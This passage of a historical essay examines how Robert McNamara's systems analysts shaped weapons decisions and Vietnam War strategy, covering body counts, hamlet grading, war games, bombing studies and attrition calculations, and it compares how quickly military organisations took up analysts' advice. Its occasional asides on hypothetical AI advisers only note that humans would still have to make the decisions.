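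That answer depended on aiming at cities. If the aim is to destroy the enemy's missiles before they can be fired, each new enemy missile adds a target and moves the point where the curve flattens. The American war plan adopted in 1962 aimed most weapons at Soviet forces and only 18 per cent at cities and industry. Air Force Magazine reports that McNamara then began to turn against this strategy, in part because the services could use it to justify bigger budgets. Marginal analysis could show how many warheads each aim required, but not which aim to pursue, and McNamara seems to have decided that partly on cost. An AI adviser could have calculated both curves in seconds, but somebody would still have had to choose the aim.

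He had better evidence against a related idea, that the United States could limit the damage from a nuclear war by buying defences. Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, spent most of a year comparing missile defences, air defences, fallout shelters and attacks on Soviet weapons. According to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study concluded that offensive weapons had the advantage over defences. Kent worked for the Pentagon's research directorate, which competed with Systems Analysis, so his support carried more weight than another paper from Enthoven's staff would have.

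### The B-70, Skybolt and the TFX

The B-70 was a planned bomber that would fly at three times the speed of sound. General Curtis LeMay, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, had spent his career getting bombers that flew higher, faster and farther. As head of SAC, he had ranked ballistic missiles last among its funding priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Enthoven's objection to the B-70 came directly from the bases study. However fast it flew, the bomber would spend most of its time on a few airfields where missiles could destroy it. It was also vulnerable to anti-aircraft missiles and very expensive.

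The Air Force replied that a bomber, unlike a missile, could take off on a warning and come back if the warning was false. Enthoven answered that a bomber had to take off on a warning only because it was so easy to destroy on the ground. He was right about the B-70, but the Air Force had a point too, because a president who can recall his weapons has more time to find out whether an attack is real.

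McNamara cut the B-70 to a few prototypes in 1961. President Eisenhower had already tried to do so in 1959, so the analysts were not alone in wanting the cut. Carl Vinson, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, threatened in 1962 to order the administration to spend more on it, and backed down only after President Kennedy appealed to him in person. The Air Force ended up with two aircraft. The decision has held up well, because better anti-aircraft missiles forced American bombers to fly low, where the B-70's ability to fly high and fast would have been little use.

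The other half of this decision shows how much the client mattered. In the late 1950s RAND had told the Air Force that Polaris was a good weapon and that the Air Force should not oppose it, but the Air Force had no reason to help the Navy get more submarines. In 1961 Kennedy and McNamara, advised by some of the same analysts, sped up Polaris and Minuteman within months of taking office. To help pay for this, they retired the B-47s whose bases Wohlstetter had worked to protect.

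Skybolt was a ballistic missile that a bomber would launch in flight. Enthoven's staff thought it would cost too much for a weapon that depended on bombers surviving at their bases, and its first five test launches failed. McNamara cancelled it at the end of 1962, although most of the Chiefs wanted to keep it. His judgement of the weapon was sound, because Minuteman and Polaris could do the same job. But Britain had cancelled its own missile in 1960 and was relying on Skybolt to keep its bombers useful. The cancellation caused a crisis between the two governments that ended only when Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris instead. American officials had known of the British interest in advance but had not worked out what to offer in return, and comparing costs per target destroyed gave them no reason to work it out.

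The TFX decision was the one most people associated with McNamara's methods, but it relied the least on analysis. The TFX, later called the F-111, was a single aircraft for both the Air Force and the Navy, and McNamara expected it to save about a billion dollars. Both services had doubts, because the Air Force wanted a heavy aircraft to fly long distances at low level and the Navy needed a light one that could land on a ship. In November 1962 McNamara gave the contract to General Dynamics, overruling the officers who had preferred Boeing's design. He argued that the two versions of General Dynamics' design would have more parts in common and that Boeing's cost figures were unrealistic. But he had no detailed independent estimate to compare with those figures, and Enthoven's staff had little part in the choice.

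The costs rose sharply. The Navy's version proved too heavy, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968. The Air Force's version had a bad start but became an effective long-range bomber that served until the 1990s. The military's advice had been better than McNamara's judgment on the central question of whether one aircraft could suit both services. His reputation for careful analysis probably made the decision look better founded than it was.

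### The backlash

The Senate opened an investigation into the TFX contract in 1963. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, proposed in a letter to the White House that the administration shift the debate from the contract's merits, which he thought the public could not judge, to whether generals and arms makers would dominate the civilians in charge. Civilian control was a real issue, but avoiding the merits was odd for a department that had promised to settle such questions with figures.

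Closing bases also met political resistance. Enthoven recalled wanting to move soldiers to Germany from old forts in South Dakota that had seen no action for a century. The owner of the drugstore across the street would write to his senator and threaten to fund an opponent, while nobody wrote to ask for a more cost-effective army. Many members of the armed services committees came from states with large bases, and they often wanted to spend more on defence than McNamara did.

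The Chiefs resented the new officials' manner as well as their decisions. McNamara refused to speak at military colleges because he did not consider them worthy academic institutions. General Maxwell Taylor, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1962, was struck by how seldom they now disagreed with one another. He explained that they knew he was close to McNamara and would never bring him a paper that he would not support. McNamara was therefore getting more unified advice than before, but he learned less from it about what his generals thought.

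The services also hired analysts. In 1966 the Navy set up a systems analysis division under Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the Navy. This improved the arguments on both sides, since Enthoven's staff could no longer win just because nobody else had a calculation. But Schlesinger warned that it was exceedingly hard for an agency to accept the spirit of systems analysis and rather easy to learn the language. In his best example, from outside defence, the Bureau of Reclamation had justified a dam at Marble Canyon, on the Colorado River, by assuming that it would run at 80 per cent of capacity. The Bureau later reduced the figure to 50 per cent, and nobody made it redo the sums. If the yearly costs stayed the same, each unit of electricity would have cost 60 per cent more. A minister whose departments each had an AI system to argue their case would face the same problem, with more fluent reports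 to check.

Schlesinger thought the worst bias came from people who honestly believed they were right, so he did not expect better staff to solve the problem. Officials examined proposals less strictly when they liked them, and those who stopped their subordinates from committing the department too early were happy to commit their own superiors. Over time, they would also defend decisions that carried their names. He expected this of McNamara's Pentagon as much as of anyone else.

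He also called the Defense Department an "abnormally easy place" to apply systems analysis. The Secretary had the legal power to impose his decisions, and few voters depended on the military's services. Researchers had been studying defence problems for years before 1961, so McNamara had a stock of findings ready to use. Civilian departments had none of these advantages. Their politicians also gained more by announcing a programme than by asking its full cost. President Johnson was telling those departments to adopt systems analysis while he launched new programmes without asking their full cost.

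Still, Schlesinger mostly approved of systems analysis. He thought it sharpened the judgement even of officials who used it to justify a decision they had already made, and forced people to admit what their preferences cost. He wrote that McNamara's great savings came from removing waste that served nobody's purpose. This suggests that the office succeeded most quickly where the fewest people opposed it.

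McNamara had authority over the budget, but he could not make allied governments and his own generals believe his analysts. Enthoven's staff compared the forces of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, by counting soldiers, tanks and guns instead of divisions, and found the two sides roughly equal. If they were right, NATO could, at a modest extra cost, defend itself without using nuclear weapons early. But officers were used to counting divisions and thought it safer to overestimate an enemy, and some people suspected Enthoven of wanting to disarm. In the mid-1980s he was still complaining to American Heritage that the West believed itself hopelessly outnumbered.

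McNamara left in February 1968 and Enthoven in January 1969. President Nixon had promised to root out the "whiz-kid approach", and his administration let the services propose their own forces again, within budget limits set from above. The Systems Analysis office survived, but it now reviewed the services' proposals instead of writing the first drafts itself.

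## Systems analysis and the Vietnam War

McNamara's analysts could change what the Pentagon bought because he controlled the money, but they had no such power over the war in Vietnam. Their office advised McNamara on how many troops to send, but General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces there from 1964 to 1968, decided how the troops fought. Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, said shortly before he left office that analysis was hardly used in military operations.

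By January 1967 about 380,000 American troops were in South Vietnam. They were helping its government fight the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency, and the North Vietnamese army, which sent men and supplies south through Laos. Westmoreland pursued a strategy of attrition, trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam since early 1965.

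Critics of McNamara's methods make two accusations that people often treat as one. The first is that American leaders believed they were winning because they trusted misleading numbers. The second is that leaders ignored analysts who had found that the strategy was failing.

### Counting bodies

The VVA Veteran traces the attrition strategy to July 1965, when General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had a small team plan more intensive operations. The war had no front line, so commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead rather than by ground gained.

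Units counted the bodies after a fight and passed the number up through their battalion and division to Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon. Everyone in that chain had a reason to prefer a high number. Officers usually commanded a battalion for only about six months, and their superiors compared units by the ratio of enemy dead to American dead. A high count was hard to check, and a unit could include dead civilians in it. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and about six in ten of those who replied said that units often inflated the count.

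The Systems Analysis office ran into the same problem when it tried to find out how enemy soldiers were dying. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints the office's articles on the war. For one of them, analysts read reports on 77 operations in 1966, in which commanders claimed 9,458 enemy killed or captured. The analysts found enough detail to classify only 38 per cent of these, and nobody in Washington could tell whether the rest were real.

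The Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of a secret history that McNamara commissioned in 1967, accepts that the counts were too high but calls the bias reasonably consistent. A consistent bias barely affects a trend, since a doubling of enemy losses still shows up as a doubling if every count is 30 per cent too high. But an attrition strategy depends on the actual number of losses, because the commander has to compare it with the number of replacements. If the enemy can replace 3,000 men a week and the reports show 3,300 lost, the enemy force seems to be shrinking by 300 a week. If those reports are 30 per cent too high, the true loss is about 2,540 and the enemy force is growing.

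Officers used the term "crossover point" for the point at which enemy losses overtook replacements. In July 1967 Westmoreland's own intelligence staff told McNamara it was a "nebulous figure". They thought the enemy might have reached it in March and May, but said they would not know for months. But according to figures released that April, the enemy had lost nearly 25,000 men in twelve weeks, and nearly 4,000 more than that had come down from the North.

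The body count didn't mislead McNamara either, though it gave optimists a figure to quote. *Reading the American Past*, a collection of historical documents, reprints part of a report he wrote for President Johnson in October 1966. Even allowing for exaggeration, he put enemy deaths at more than 60,000 a year, but he still saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". Westmoreland had much the same figures in July 1967 when he told McNamara that the United States was winning slowly but steadily.

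### Grading the hamlets

Body counts could not show who controlled the countryside. In January 1967 the Americans introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, which covered more than 12,000 hamlets. Each month the American adviser in each district graded his hamlets from A to E on eighteen indicators. Half concerned security, such as Viet Cong activity nearby, and half development, such as schools and clinics. A computer averaged the grades, and officials counted everyone in an A, B or C hamlet as relatively secure.

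Averaging security and development scores could hide danger. If E counts as 1 and A as 5, a hamlet that scores 2 on every security indicator and 4 on every development indicator averages 3, or a C. Its people would have counted as relatively secure because they had a school and a clinic, even if guerrillas came most nights.

An adviser typically graded about fifty hamlets and spent a year in the country. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese, so they relied on the South Vietnamese district chief, who wanted his district to look good. The advisers' superiors also took the grades as a sign of how well the advisers were doing. The Simulmatics Corporation, a research company that audited the system for the Army, concluded in 1968 that it was basically sound for following the country as a whole but less reliable for a single hamlet. In 1970 the Americans replaced the grades with factual questions. A computer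 scored the answers by a formula that advisers did not know, which made it harder for them to aim at a particular result.

The system could record bad news. The share of the population rated relatively secure fell from 67 per cent at the end of 1967 to about 60 per cent after the Tet offensive, the communist attack on South Vietnam's cities that began at the end of January 1968. By the early 1970s the share was above 90 per cent, yet South Vietnam fell in 1975. The grades may still have been accurate, because they measured the guerrillas' hold on the villages, and South Vietnam fell to a regular army with tanks.

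The hamlet data also contained evidence, which nobody extracted during the war, that bombing increased Viet Cong activity. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found it after reconstructing the scoring formula, and reported it in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). The computer rounded its scores, so two almost identical hamlets could get different grades, and the one with the worse grade was more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubin estimated the effect of bombing by comparing such hamlets. A superhuman adviser might have found this in 1970, but somebody would still have had to order an end to the bombing.

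### The war games

The evidence for the second accusation starts with war games held before the bombing. From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of games on Southeast Asia called SIGMA, in which officials and officers played the governments involved. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I 64 Final Report* covers a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about fifteen people. Umpires judged the results of each move instead of applying fixed rules. The Pentagon held another game late that summer. Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam, according to Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985).

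In the wargames, the American teams kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, but it kept fighting. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, find the same result throughout the series, although the players, scenarios and rules changed. The games also predicted trouble with American public opinion. After the first game, in 1962, the communist team said it had been trying to win, even if that took years, while the American side seemed to be trying not to lose.

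The games led some powerful players to lose confidence in bombing, including John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. In 1964 Ball asked the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But General LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they gave too much to human emotion and too little to calculations of damage. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, also dismissed them. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to Johnson, and sustained bombing began in March 1965.

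The sceptics had a point, because when umpires decide what each move achieves, bombing fails in the game if they believe it would fail in the war. RAND had criticised Air Force games in the 1950s for similarly building in the answer. Officials could reasonably have refused to treat SIGMA as proof. But the case for bombing also rested on guesses about how North Vietnam would react, and the games were at least a reason to write down in advance what result would count as failure.

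### Oil, bombing and North Vietnam's will

The Joint Chiefs thought the bombing was achieving little because it was too limited. In November 1965 they proposed attacking North Vietnam's oil, all of which it imported. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, reports that 97 per cent of the storage capacity was at thirteen sites, and that the Americans had hit only four of them. The oil looked like the kind of target Spaatz had attacked successfully in Germany.

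The raids began on 29 June 1966 and reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the bulk oil storage within a month. By September the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency agreed that the raids had failed. Tankers now unloaded into barges offshore, and more of the oil arrived in drums, which the North Vietnamese could scatter around the country. North Vietnam also needed much less fuel than Germany had, and its supplies came mostly from the Soviet Union, which American bombers could not attack.

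McNamara had supported the oil raids, and their failure changed his mind. So did a study that summer by JASON, a group of leading scientists who advised the government through the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Pentagon historians thought the study had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on him. A second JASON study, in 1967, found that the bombing had "no measurable effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. The flow of men and supplies had greatly increased since the bombing began. North Vietnam had little industry to destroy, its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and its people were good at repairing roads and finding new routes.

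McNamara never again recommended a major escalation of the bombing. In January 1967 he told senators that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow south. But Johnson did not restrict the raids to the southern part of North Vietnam until 31 March 1968, about nineteen months after the first JASON study.

The JASON scientists' second proposal in 1966 was a barrier of sensors, mines and aircraft to stop men and supplies from reaching the South. Many military experts thought it impractical, but within weeks McNamara set up an organisation to build it, and by April 1967 the Pentagon had approved nearly 8,000 troops for it. McNamara could order the barrier himself, while only Johnson could stop the bombing. The barrier was taken up faster than the scientists' first proposal, but it was the less sound of the two and did not stop the infiltration.

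The intelligence agencies were more divided than the scientists, so a president who wanted to continue the bombing could cite respectable advice. In December 1965 the CIA's Board of National Estimates described North Vietnam's will to continue as virtually unshakeable in the short run. The CIA's *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam* found that bombing had no discernible effect on that will, though it had raised morale in the South. But at one point the military intelligence agencies hoped that heavier bombing and more American troops might eventually break North Vietnam's will. The CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* argued that the bombing would work better if it concentrated on targets in the north of the country. The Senate study suggests that the agencies may have adjusted their estimates to suit the growing pressure for more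 bombing.

The CIA also disagreed with Westmoreland's headquarters about the size of the enemy's forces. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, argued from captured documents that the communists had about half a million people or more, while the military's figure was under 300,000. Much of the difference consisted of part-time village militia, whom Westmoreland's staff did not want to count as soldiers. The CIA gave way in September 1967, and that November's official estimate left the militia out of the total. The military had a fair argument, because most of the militia were poorly armed. But they planted mines and booby traps, and those who died were probably included in the body count. Including them in the body count but not in the estimate of enemy strength would make the enemy's forces seem to shrink faster than they were.

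### Who chose the fights

On 18 March 1967 Westmoreland asked for more troops beyond the number already approved, about 84,000 as a "minimum essential" request and about 200,000 as an "optimum" one. Enthoven's staff tested whether either force could make attrition work by comparing expected enemy losses with an intelligence estimate that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely.

The first three columns of figures below come from their work, as recorded in the Pentagon Papers. The last column gives the time needed to eliminate an enemy force of 280,000, roughly the Pentagon Papers' total for the enemy's regular and irregular forces in early 1967.

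| American force | Weekly enemy losses at the 1966 average rate | Weekly enemy losses at the early 1967 peak rate | Peak losses minus replacements | Years to eliminate 280,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already approved, about 480,000 | 2,121 | 3,188 | −77 | Never |
| Minimum essential, about 560,000 | 2,265 | 3,404 | 139 | 39 |
| Optimum, about 676,000 | 2,460 | 3,696 | 431 | 12 |

The largest force would have needed more than ten years to wear down the enemy, even if it had kept up the pace of the best three months of the war so far. At the 1966 rate, no force on the list would have inflicted losses nearly as fast as the enemy could replace them.

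These projections also assumed that enemy losses would rise in proportion to allied strength. During 1966, American forces had grown by 23 per cent, but enemy losses had risen by only 13 per cent. If losses had responded that weakly again, the optimum force would have killed only about 210 more men a week than the enemy could replace, and the projected twelve years would have become about twenty-six.

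The office's next argument was more damaging, because it suggested that the enemy decided how many men he lost. S. L. A. Marshall, a military historian, and F. J. West had compiled detailed accounts of fighting in 1966, and the analysts classified 56 engagements by how they began. The enemy attacked or ambushed the Americans in 37 of them. In 7, American troops moved against an enemy who was hidden, dug in and ready. American commanders knew reasonably well what they were attacking in only 3. The Americans ambushed the enemy in 5, and the other 4 were chance meetings.

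An Army study of different battles also found that the enemy started most of them (88 per cent). In the reports on 77 operations, 62 per cent of the ground-combat losses that the analysts could classify came from fights the enemy had sought. Enthoven concluded that the enemy could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week no matter how many Americans arrived. Morse and Kimball had seen a similar problem at sea, where extra patrols found fewer U-boats than expected because the U-boats dived.

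With only 56 fights, even a random sample would put the share in which the enemy had surprise on his side at 79 per cent, give or take about 11 points. This sample was not random, because historians tend to write up dramatic fights such as ambushes. A more serious objection is that in at least 30 of the 56 the American unit was landing or on the move, so although the enemy chose to fight, American operations gave him the opportunity. Westmoreland also argued that his operations kept the enemy away from recruits and rice on the coast, which the attrition figures could not measure. These are reasons to keep troops in the field, but they don't support the claim that more troops would wear the enemy out.

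The office published the analysis in May 1967 in its *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, which ran for fifty issues between 1967 and 1972. About 350 copies a month went to the Pentagon, the White House, the State Department, the CIA and the headquarters in Saigon. The editors invited critics to reply and printed their rebuttals. In a November 1968 survey, 52 of the 55 readers who answered called the report useful. Its estimated readership was between 500 and 950.

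### The troop request of 1967

Enthoven took a memorandum on the request to McNamara on 1 May. It included the attrition figures but opened with a political argument. Enthoven wrote that the Americans were fighting nationalism, which he called the strongest political current in the world. He described a race between the growth of a stable South Vietnam and the loss of American public support. He argued that more troops would speed up the loss of support without helping South Vietnam become stable, and recommended sending none.

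The office calculated in an appendix that the United States already had more infantry battalions in South Vietnam than it needed. At the end of 1966 the Americans and their foreign allies had 98 there. By the office's count, 34 were patrolling around bases, 46 were on operations based on good intelligence, and 18 were doing little of value. Since the 46 seemed to be holding off 151 enemy battalions, the office reasoned that each could handle about three. It concluded that the 18, and 10 more that were still arriving, were surplus.

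This was the weakest part of the case. The analysts assumed that the enemy threat would stay the same if 28 battalions left, although an enemy commander who saw them leave would probably have attacked more. Nine months before the Tet offensive, they also took the enemy's lack of success as proof that the force was big enough.

In their own calculations, Westmoreland's staff treated the battalions needed to guard the borders and protect the population as a fixed overhead, so most new battalions would be free to attack. They calculated that raising the total from 262 battalions to 289 would increase the force available for offensives by about a third. This was true as far as it went, but it did not address Enthoven's point that the enemy could avoid the troops looking for them.

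McNamara already agreed with Enthoven. He had asked his assistant John McNaughton to draft a memorandum to Johnson along the same lines, and he wanted Enthoven's figures to support it. He asked for more information on who controlled the fighting, and Enthoven sent him the data on the 56 engagements three days later. The draft of 19 May proposed limiting the force and accepting a political role for the Viet Cong in the South.

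Johnson had doubts too. When Westmoreland presented his request at the White House on 27 April, Johnson asked whether the enemy could add divisions as well, and where it would all end. Westmoreland estimated that the war could go on for three years with the smaller reinforcement and two with the larger.

In July McNamara went to Saigon to settle on a troop number, and Johnson approved a ceiling of 525,000, about 45,000 more than before. The Pentagon historians headed their account of the decision "Slightly More of the Same". Westmoreland got less than a quarter of his optimum request because of a limit on available troops, not because of the analysts' attrition finding. In May the Pentagon had worked out that the Army could supply roughly 60,000 more men without calling up the reserves, which Johnson wanted to avoid for political reasons. If the attrition finding had decided the matter, there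 would have been no increase, and Westmoreland would have had to change his strategy. The finding did not change how much he searched for the enemy.

### McNamara and Johnson

McNamara had wanted to get out of Vietnam for more than a year. In April 1966 he told McNaughton that he wanted to order the troops "to get out of there so bad that I can hardly stand it", according to *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, a chapter of Aurélie Basha i Novosejt's *"I Made Mistakes"* (2019) that draws on McNaughton's diary.

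McNamara was much less frank in meetings. That June he told Johnson privately that the planned oil raids scared him, but he went along with them in front of the National Security Council, saying that no senior military leader recommended anything else. In October he praised the war effort in public but sent Johnson a secret report saying that efforts to win over the villages had gone backward. His friends noticed that he argued more forcefully with them than with the president.

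Johnson also came to distrust McNamara, who was close to Senator Robert Kennedy and influenced his public criticism of the war. Johnson feared Kennedy as a rival, and by 1967 he was questioning McNamara's loyalty and stability. He restored bombing targets that McNamara had rejected and invited Wheeler to the Tuesday lunches where he discussed the war. McNamara set out his case again in a memorandum on 1 November 1967 and never received a reply. He left office at the end of February 1968.

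In the 1942 dispute over bombing Germany, Tizard lacked Cherwell's access to the prime minister. McNamara saw the president constantly, but this didn't help him because Johnson could no longer judge McNamara's findings separately from McNamara himself. An AI system wouldn't be friends with a senator, but a president might distrust it in much the same way if his rivals' allies owned the company that built it.

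Enthoven had at least one chance to speak to Johnson, at a White House lunch in 1967. Johnson asked a group of young officials with doctorates why intellectuals disliked him. Enthoven replied that the problem was mainly Vietnam and suggested that Johnson explain the war better to the public. In his interview, Enthoven regretted having had no warning of the subject, but he did not mention raising the attrition figures with Johnson.

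### The review after Tet

The Tet offensive failed militarily and the Viet Cong lost heavily, but it shocked Americans who had heard for months that the enemy was weakening. At the end of February 1968, Wheeler brought Johnson a request for another 206,000 men, and Johnson asked his new Secretary of Defense, Clark Clifford, to review it.

Clifford had supported the war. He later wrote that when he asked the Joint Chiefs how long it would take to win, whether 206,000 men would be enough and what their plan for victory was, he got no satisfactory answers. The Systems Analysis office gave his review much the same argument it had given McNamara ten months earlier, that the enemy could limit its losses and match any increase. On 31 March Johnson announced that he would restrict the bombing, send about 13,500 support troops and not run for re-election.

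The large troop increases stopped eleven months after Enthoven's memorandum. Coastal Command waited about as long for its shallow fuse, but the analysts deserve less credit than this comparison suggests, because Johnson was under other pressures to stop. In March 1968 a large reinforcement would have required calling up the reserves during a crisis over the dollar. Johnson had nearly lost the first primary election, and most of a group of elder statesmen who had backed the war in November now advised him to start getting out. He also trusted Clifford, as he no longer trusted McNamara, and had earlier used him as a detached judge of his advisers' arguments about a pause in the bombing.

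The decision did not end the attrition strategy either. In September 1968 the office published a new test of the strategy, comparing monthly combat deaths with each side's activity. Enemy attacks accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in both American and enemy deaths, while the pace of allied operations had little or no relationship with either. Months of heavy fighting like Tet would alone produce some of that correlation, but the result fitted the earlier evidence. In July, for instance, enemy deaths had fallen sharply although allied operations were at a very high level. The analysts calculated that the enemy could keep fighting for at least three more years even at the loss rates of early 1968. Sixteen months after first publishing their case, they were still arguing that attrition could not work.

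### Why the findings changed so little

In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith blamed a shortage of analysis. They wrote that nobody in Washington or Saigon systematically studied how American forces were operating, and that the Systems Analysis office played only a minor part in the war. They were defending their own record, but there is evidence for their claim. Enthoven's staff could find no calculation behind Westmoreland's request, and no group in Saigon had the standing with Westmoreland that Blackett's group had with Joubert. More analysis might have improved patrols or the use of artillery. It seems less likely that it would have changed the strategy, since analysis of the strategy already existed and hundreds of officials were reading it.

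Other critics say that the method missed political will because will cannot be counted. This fits McNamara in 1964, when he objected to the emphasis on emotion in the SIGMA games, but not Enthoven's 1967 memorandum, most of which is about nationalism and public opinion. Officers made the same criticism to support the opposite conclusion. The Joint Chiefs' staff complained in a report that the statistics left out North Vietnamese morale and stockpiles, and so understated what the bombing was achieving. They added that signs of such effects might take months or years to appear, which could have been true but also meant that no near-term result could count against the bombing.

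Robert Komer, who had advised Johnson on Vietnam and then ran the American effort to secure and develop the villages, blamed organisations. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972) he argued that each agency did what it already knew how to do. The US Army had trained to fight large enemy units, so it looked for them and built a South Vietnamese army modelled on itself. Enthoven's figures support this argument. Late in 1966 each American battalion received about 500 hours of helicopter support a month, while an equivalent South Vietnamese battalion received about 120. Supplying the South Vietnamese better would have been cheaper than sending more Americans, but Westmoreland's headquarters treated this as less urgent. Komer's explanation fits Westmoreland better than Johnson, because Johnson had no army doctrine to protect.

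For Johnson, the best explanation comes from Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon Papers, and Richard Betts. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), they argued that presidents generally knew the odds were poor but kept fighting because they thought losing South Vietnam would be worse, abroad and at home. Each did roughly what he believed was necessary to avoid defeat for the time being. Johnson's question to Westmoreland in April 1967 suggests he understood the problem before Enthoven's memorandum was finished. He also seems to have chosen the ceiling of 525,000 troops to avoid both defeat and a break with his generals.

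Gelb and Betts's argument doesn't cover everyone. Westmoreland seems to have believed he was winning, and at the start of 1967 Komer cautiously thought so too. The argument also doesn't explain why Johnson accepted such an expensive way of not losing when Enthoven was offering a cheaper one. But if they are right about Johnson, a more accurate forecast would have told him little he didn't know. He needed a way to leave that he could survive politically. McNamara and McNaughton had been looking for one since the spring of 1966, and McNaughton wrote in his diary that the problem was "how" to leave.

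## What explains fast and slow uptake

By 1966 McNamara wanted to get out of Vietnam but could not make it happen. Twenty-five years earlier, a few scientists with punched cards had changed how Coastal Command attacked submarines. The table compares these two efforts with ten others, roughly in order of uptake lag. The cost column shows what each organisation stood to lose by changing.

| Decision | Level | Who could order it | Feedback | Cost to the organisation | Uptake lag | Result |
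|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send no more fighters to France, 1940 | Strategic | War Cabinet | Daily | None for Fighter Command, high for an ally | 3 days from Dowding's letter | Transfers ended after heavy losses |
| Build a sensor barrier against infiltration, 1966 | Operational | McNamara | Slow | Nearly 8,000 troops | Weeks to start work | Did not stop infiltration |
| Speed up Polaris, 1961 | Strategic | Kennedy and McNamara | None without a nuclear war | High for the Air Force | Months, but years from RAND's first advice | 656 missiles on submarines |
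| Enlarge convoys, 1943 | Operational | Admiralty | After each crossing | A reversal of doctrine | Undated, probably a few months | Fewer losses, by an unknown amount |
| Paint aircraft white, 1941 | Tactical | Coastal Command | Months | Paint | About 6 months | Perhaps 20% more detections |
| Keep the B-47s at home, 1953 | Strategic | Air Force | None without a nuclear war | Small | About 10 months | New plans for some of the wings |
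| Explode depth charges near the surface, 1941 | Tactical | Coastal Command and the Admiralty | Months | None | About 12 months, over half of it waiting for a fuse | Kills per attack at least doubled, with help from Torpex |
| Move long-range bombers to the Atlantic, 1942 | Strategic | War Cabinet, and the Americans for their own aircraft | Months | Aircraft for bombing Germany | About 12 months | Several dozen Liberators by May 1943 |
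| Restrict the bombing of North Vietnam, 1966 | Strategic | Johnson | Months, and disputed | A break with the Joint Chiefs | About 19 months | Fewer targets, but the bombing went on |
| Widen the Lancaster's escape hatch | Tactical | Bomber Command | Months | Small | About 2 years | Arrived when the war was nearly over |
| Rely less on bombing German cities, 1942 | Strategic | War Cabinet | Over a year | The RAF's main strategy | Never | The bombing went ahead |
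| Give up attrition in Vietnam, 1967 | Strategic | Johnson and Westmoreland | Monthly, and disputed | The Army's strategy | Still waiting after 16 months | Large troop increases stopped after 11 months |

### War, peace and feedback

Armed forces did not consistently act on advice faster in wartime. The seven cases from the Second World War range from three days to never. The median was about a year, slightly longer than the Air Force took to act on advice about its bomber bases when there was no major war. The Vietnam cases include one of the shortest lags and some of the longest.

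War probably shortens arguments over new advice. Officers needed four or five months to accept the shallow depth setting, while the Air Force spent most of 1953 deciding whether it believed the bases study. But the effect may depend on whether a country thinks it could lose. Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* finds that some sixteen years of small wars after 2001 had little observable effect on the pace or direction of American innovation, which still aimed at a big war against another great power. Ukraine moved much faster, making unmanned systems a separate branch of its forces in February 2024, two years after the full-scale Russian invasion. In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko credits the threat to the country's survival and constant feedback from the battlefield, though he is describing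 his own army's success.

Even so, Bomber Command and Coastal Command fought the same enemy in the same years, and one listened to its scientists much more than the other. The threat they shared can't explain that difference.

Feedback, too, explains only some of the cases. In a study of the horse cavalry cited by Schlesinger, E. L. Katzenbach partly blamed the survival of obsolete forces on the difficulty of testing them between wars. A quick test can help, as when Coastal Command's photographs of its attacks settled much of the dispute over the 600-pound bomb. But the Air Force changed its basing plans without any feedback. And although American intelligence agencies agreed by September 1966 that the raids on North Vietnam's oil had failed, Johnson didn't restrict the bombing for another year and a half.

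### Civilians or promotions

Political scientists have mostly studied how armed forces come to fight in new ways, a bigger change than most of those in the table. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. It draws on organisation theory, which predicts that armed forces will protect their routines, and balance of power theory, which predicts that a threatened state will overrule them. As Small Wars Journal (2025) summarises Posen's account, civilian leaders force the change but don't know enough to design it, so they work through mavericks, officers who agree that their service has to change. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) adds that a recent failure or spare resources can also move a reluctant service.

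Polaris fits Posen's argument well. The Air Force did nothing with RAND's advice, and then a civilian who controlled the budget acted on it within months. But McNamara also forced the TFX on two unwilling services, whose objections turned out to be right. Coastal Command fits less well, because its civilian scientists could not give orders and no minister had to make Joubert listen to them. Fear of defeat can also work against good advice. If Gelb and Betts are right, it kept Johnson in Vietnam.

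In *Winning the Next War*, Stephen Rosen (1994) argues that military services mostly change themselves. In peacetime, respected senior officers have to work out a new theory of victory and then create careers for younger officers who practise it. Civilians can speed this up, but they don't control promotions. President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for counterinsurgency, but Rosen argues that this had little effect because officers who specialised in counterinsurgency did not advance. He also thinks mavericks can do harm, because a service stubbornly resists people it regards as outsiders.

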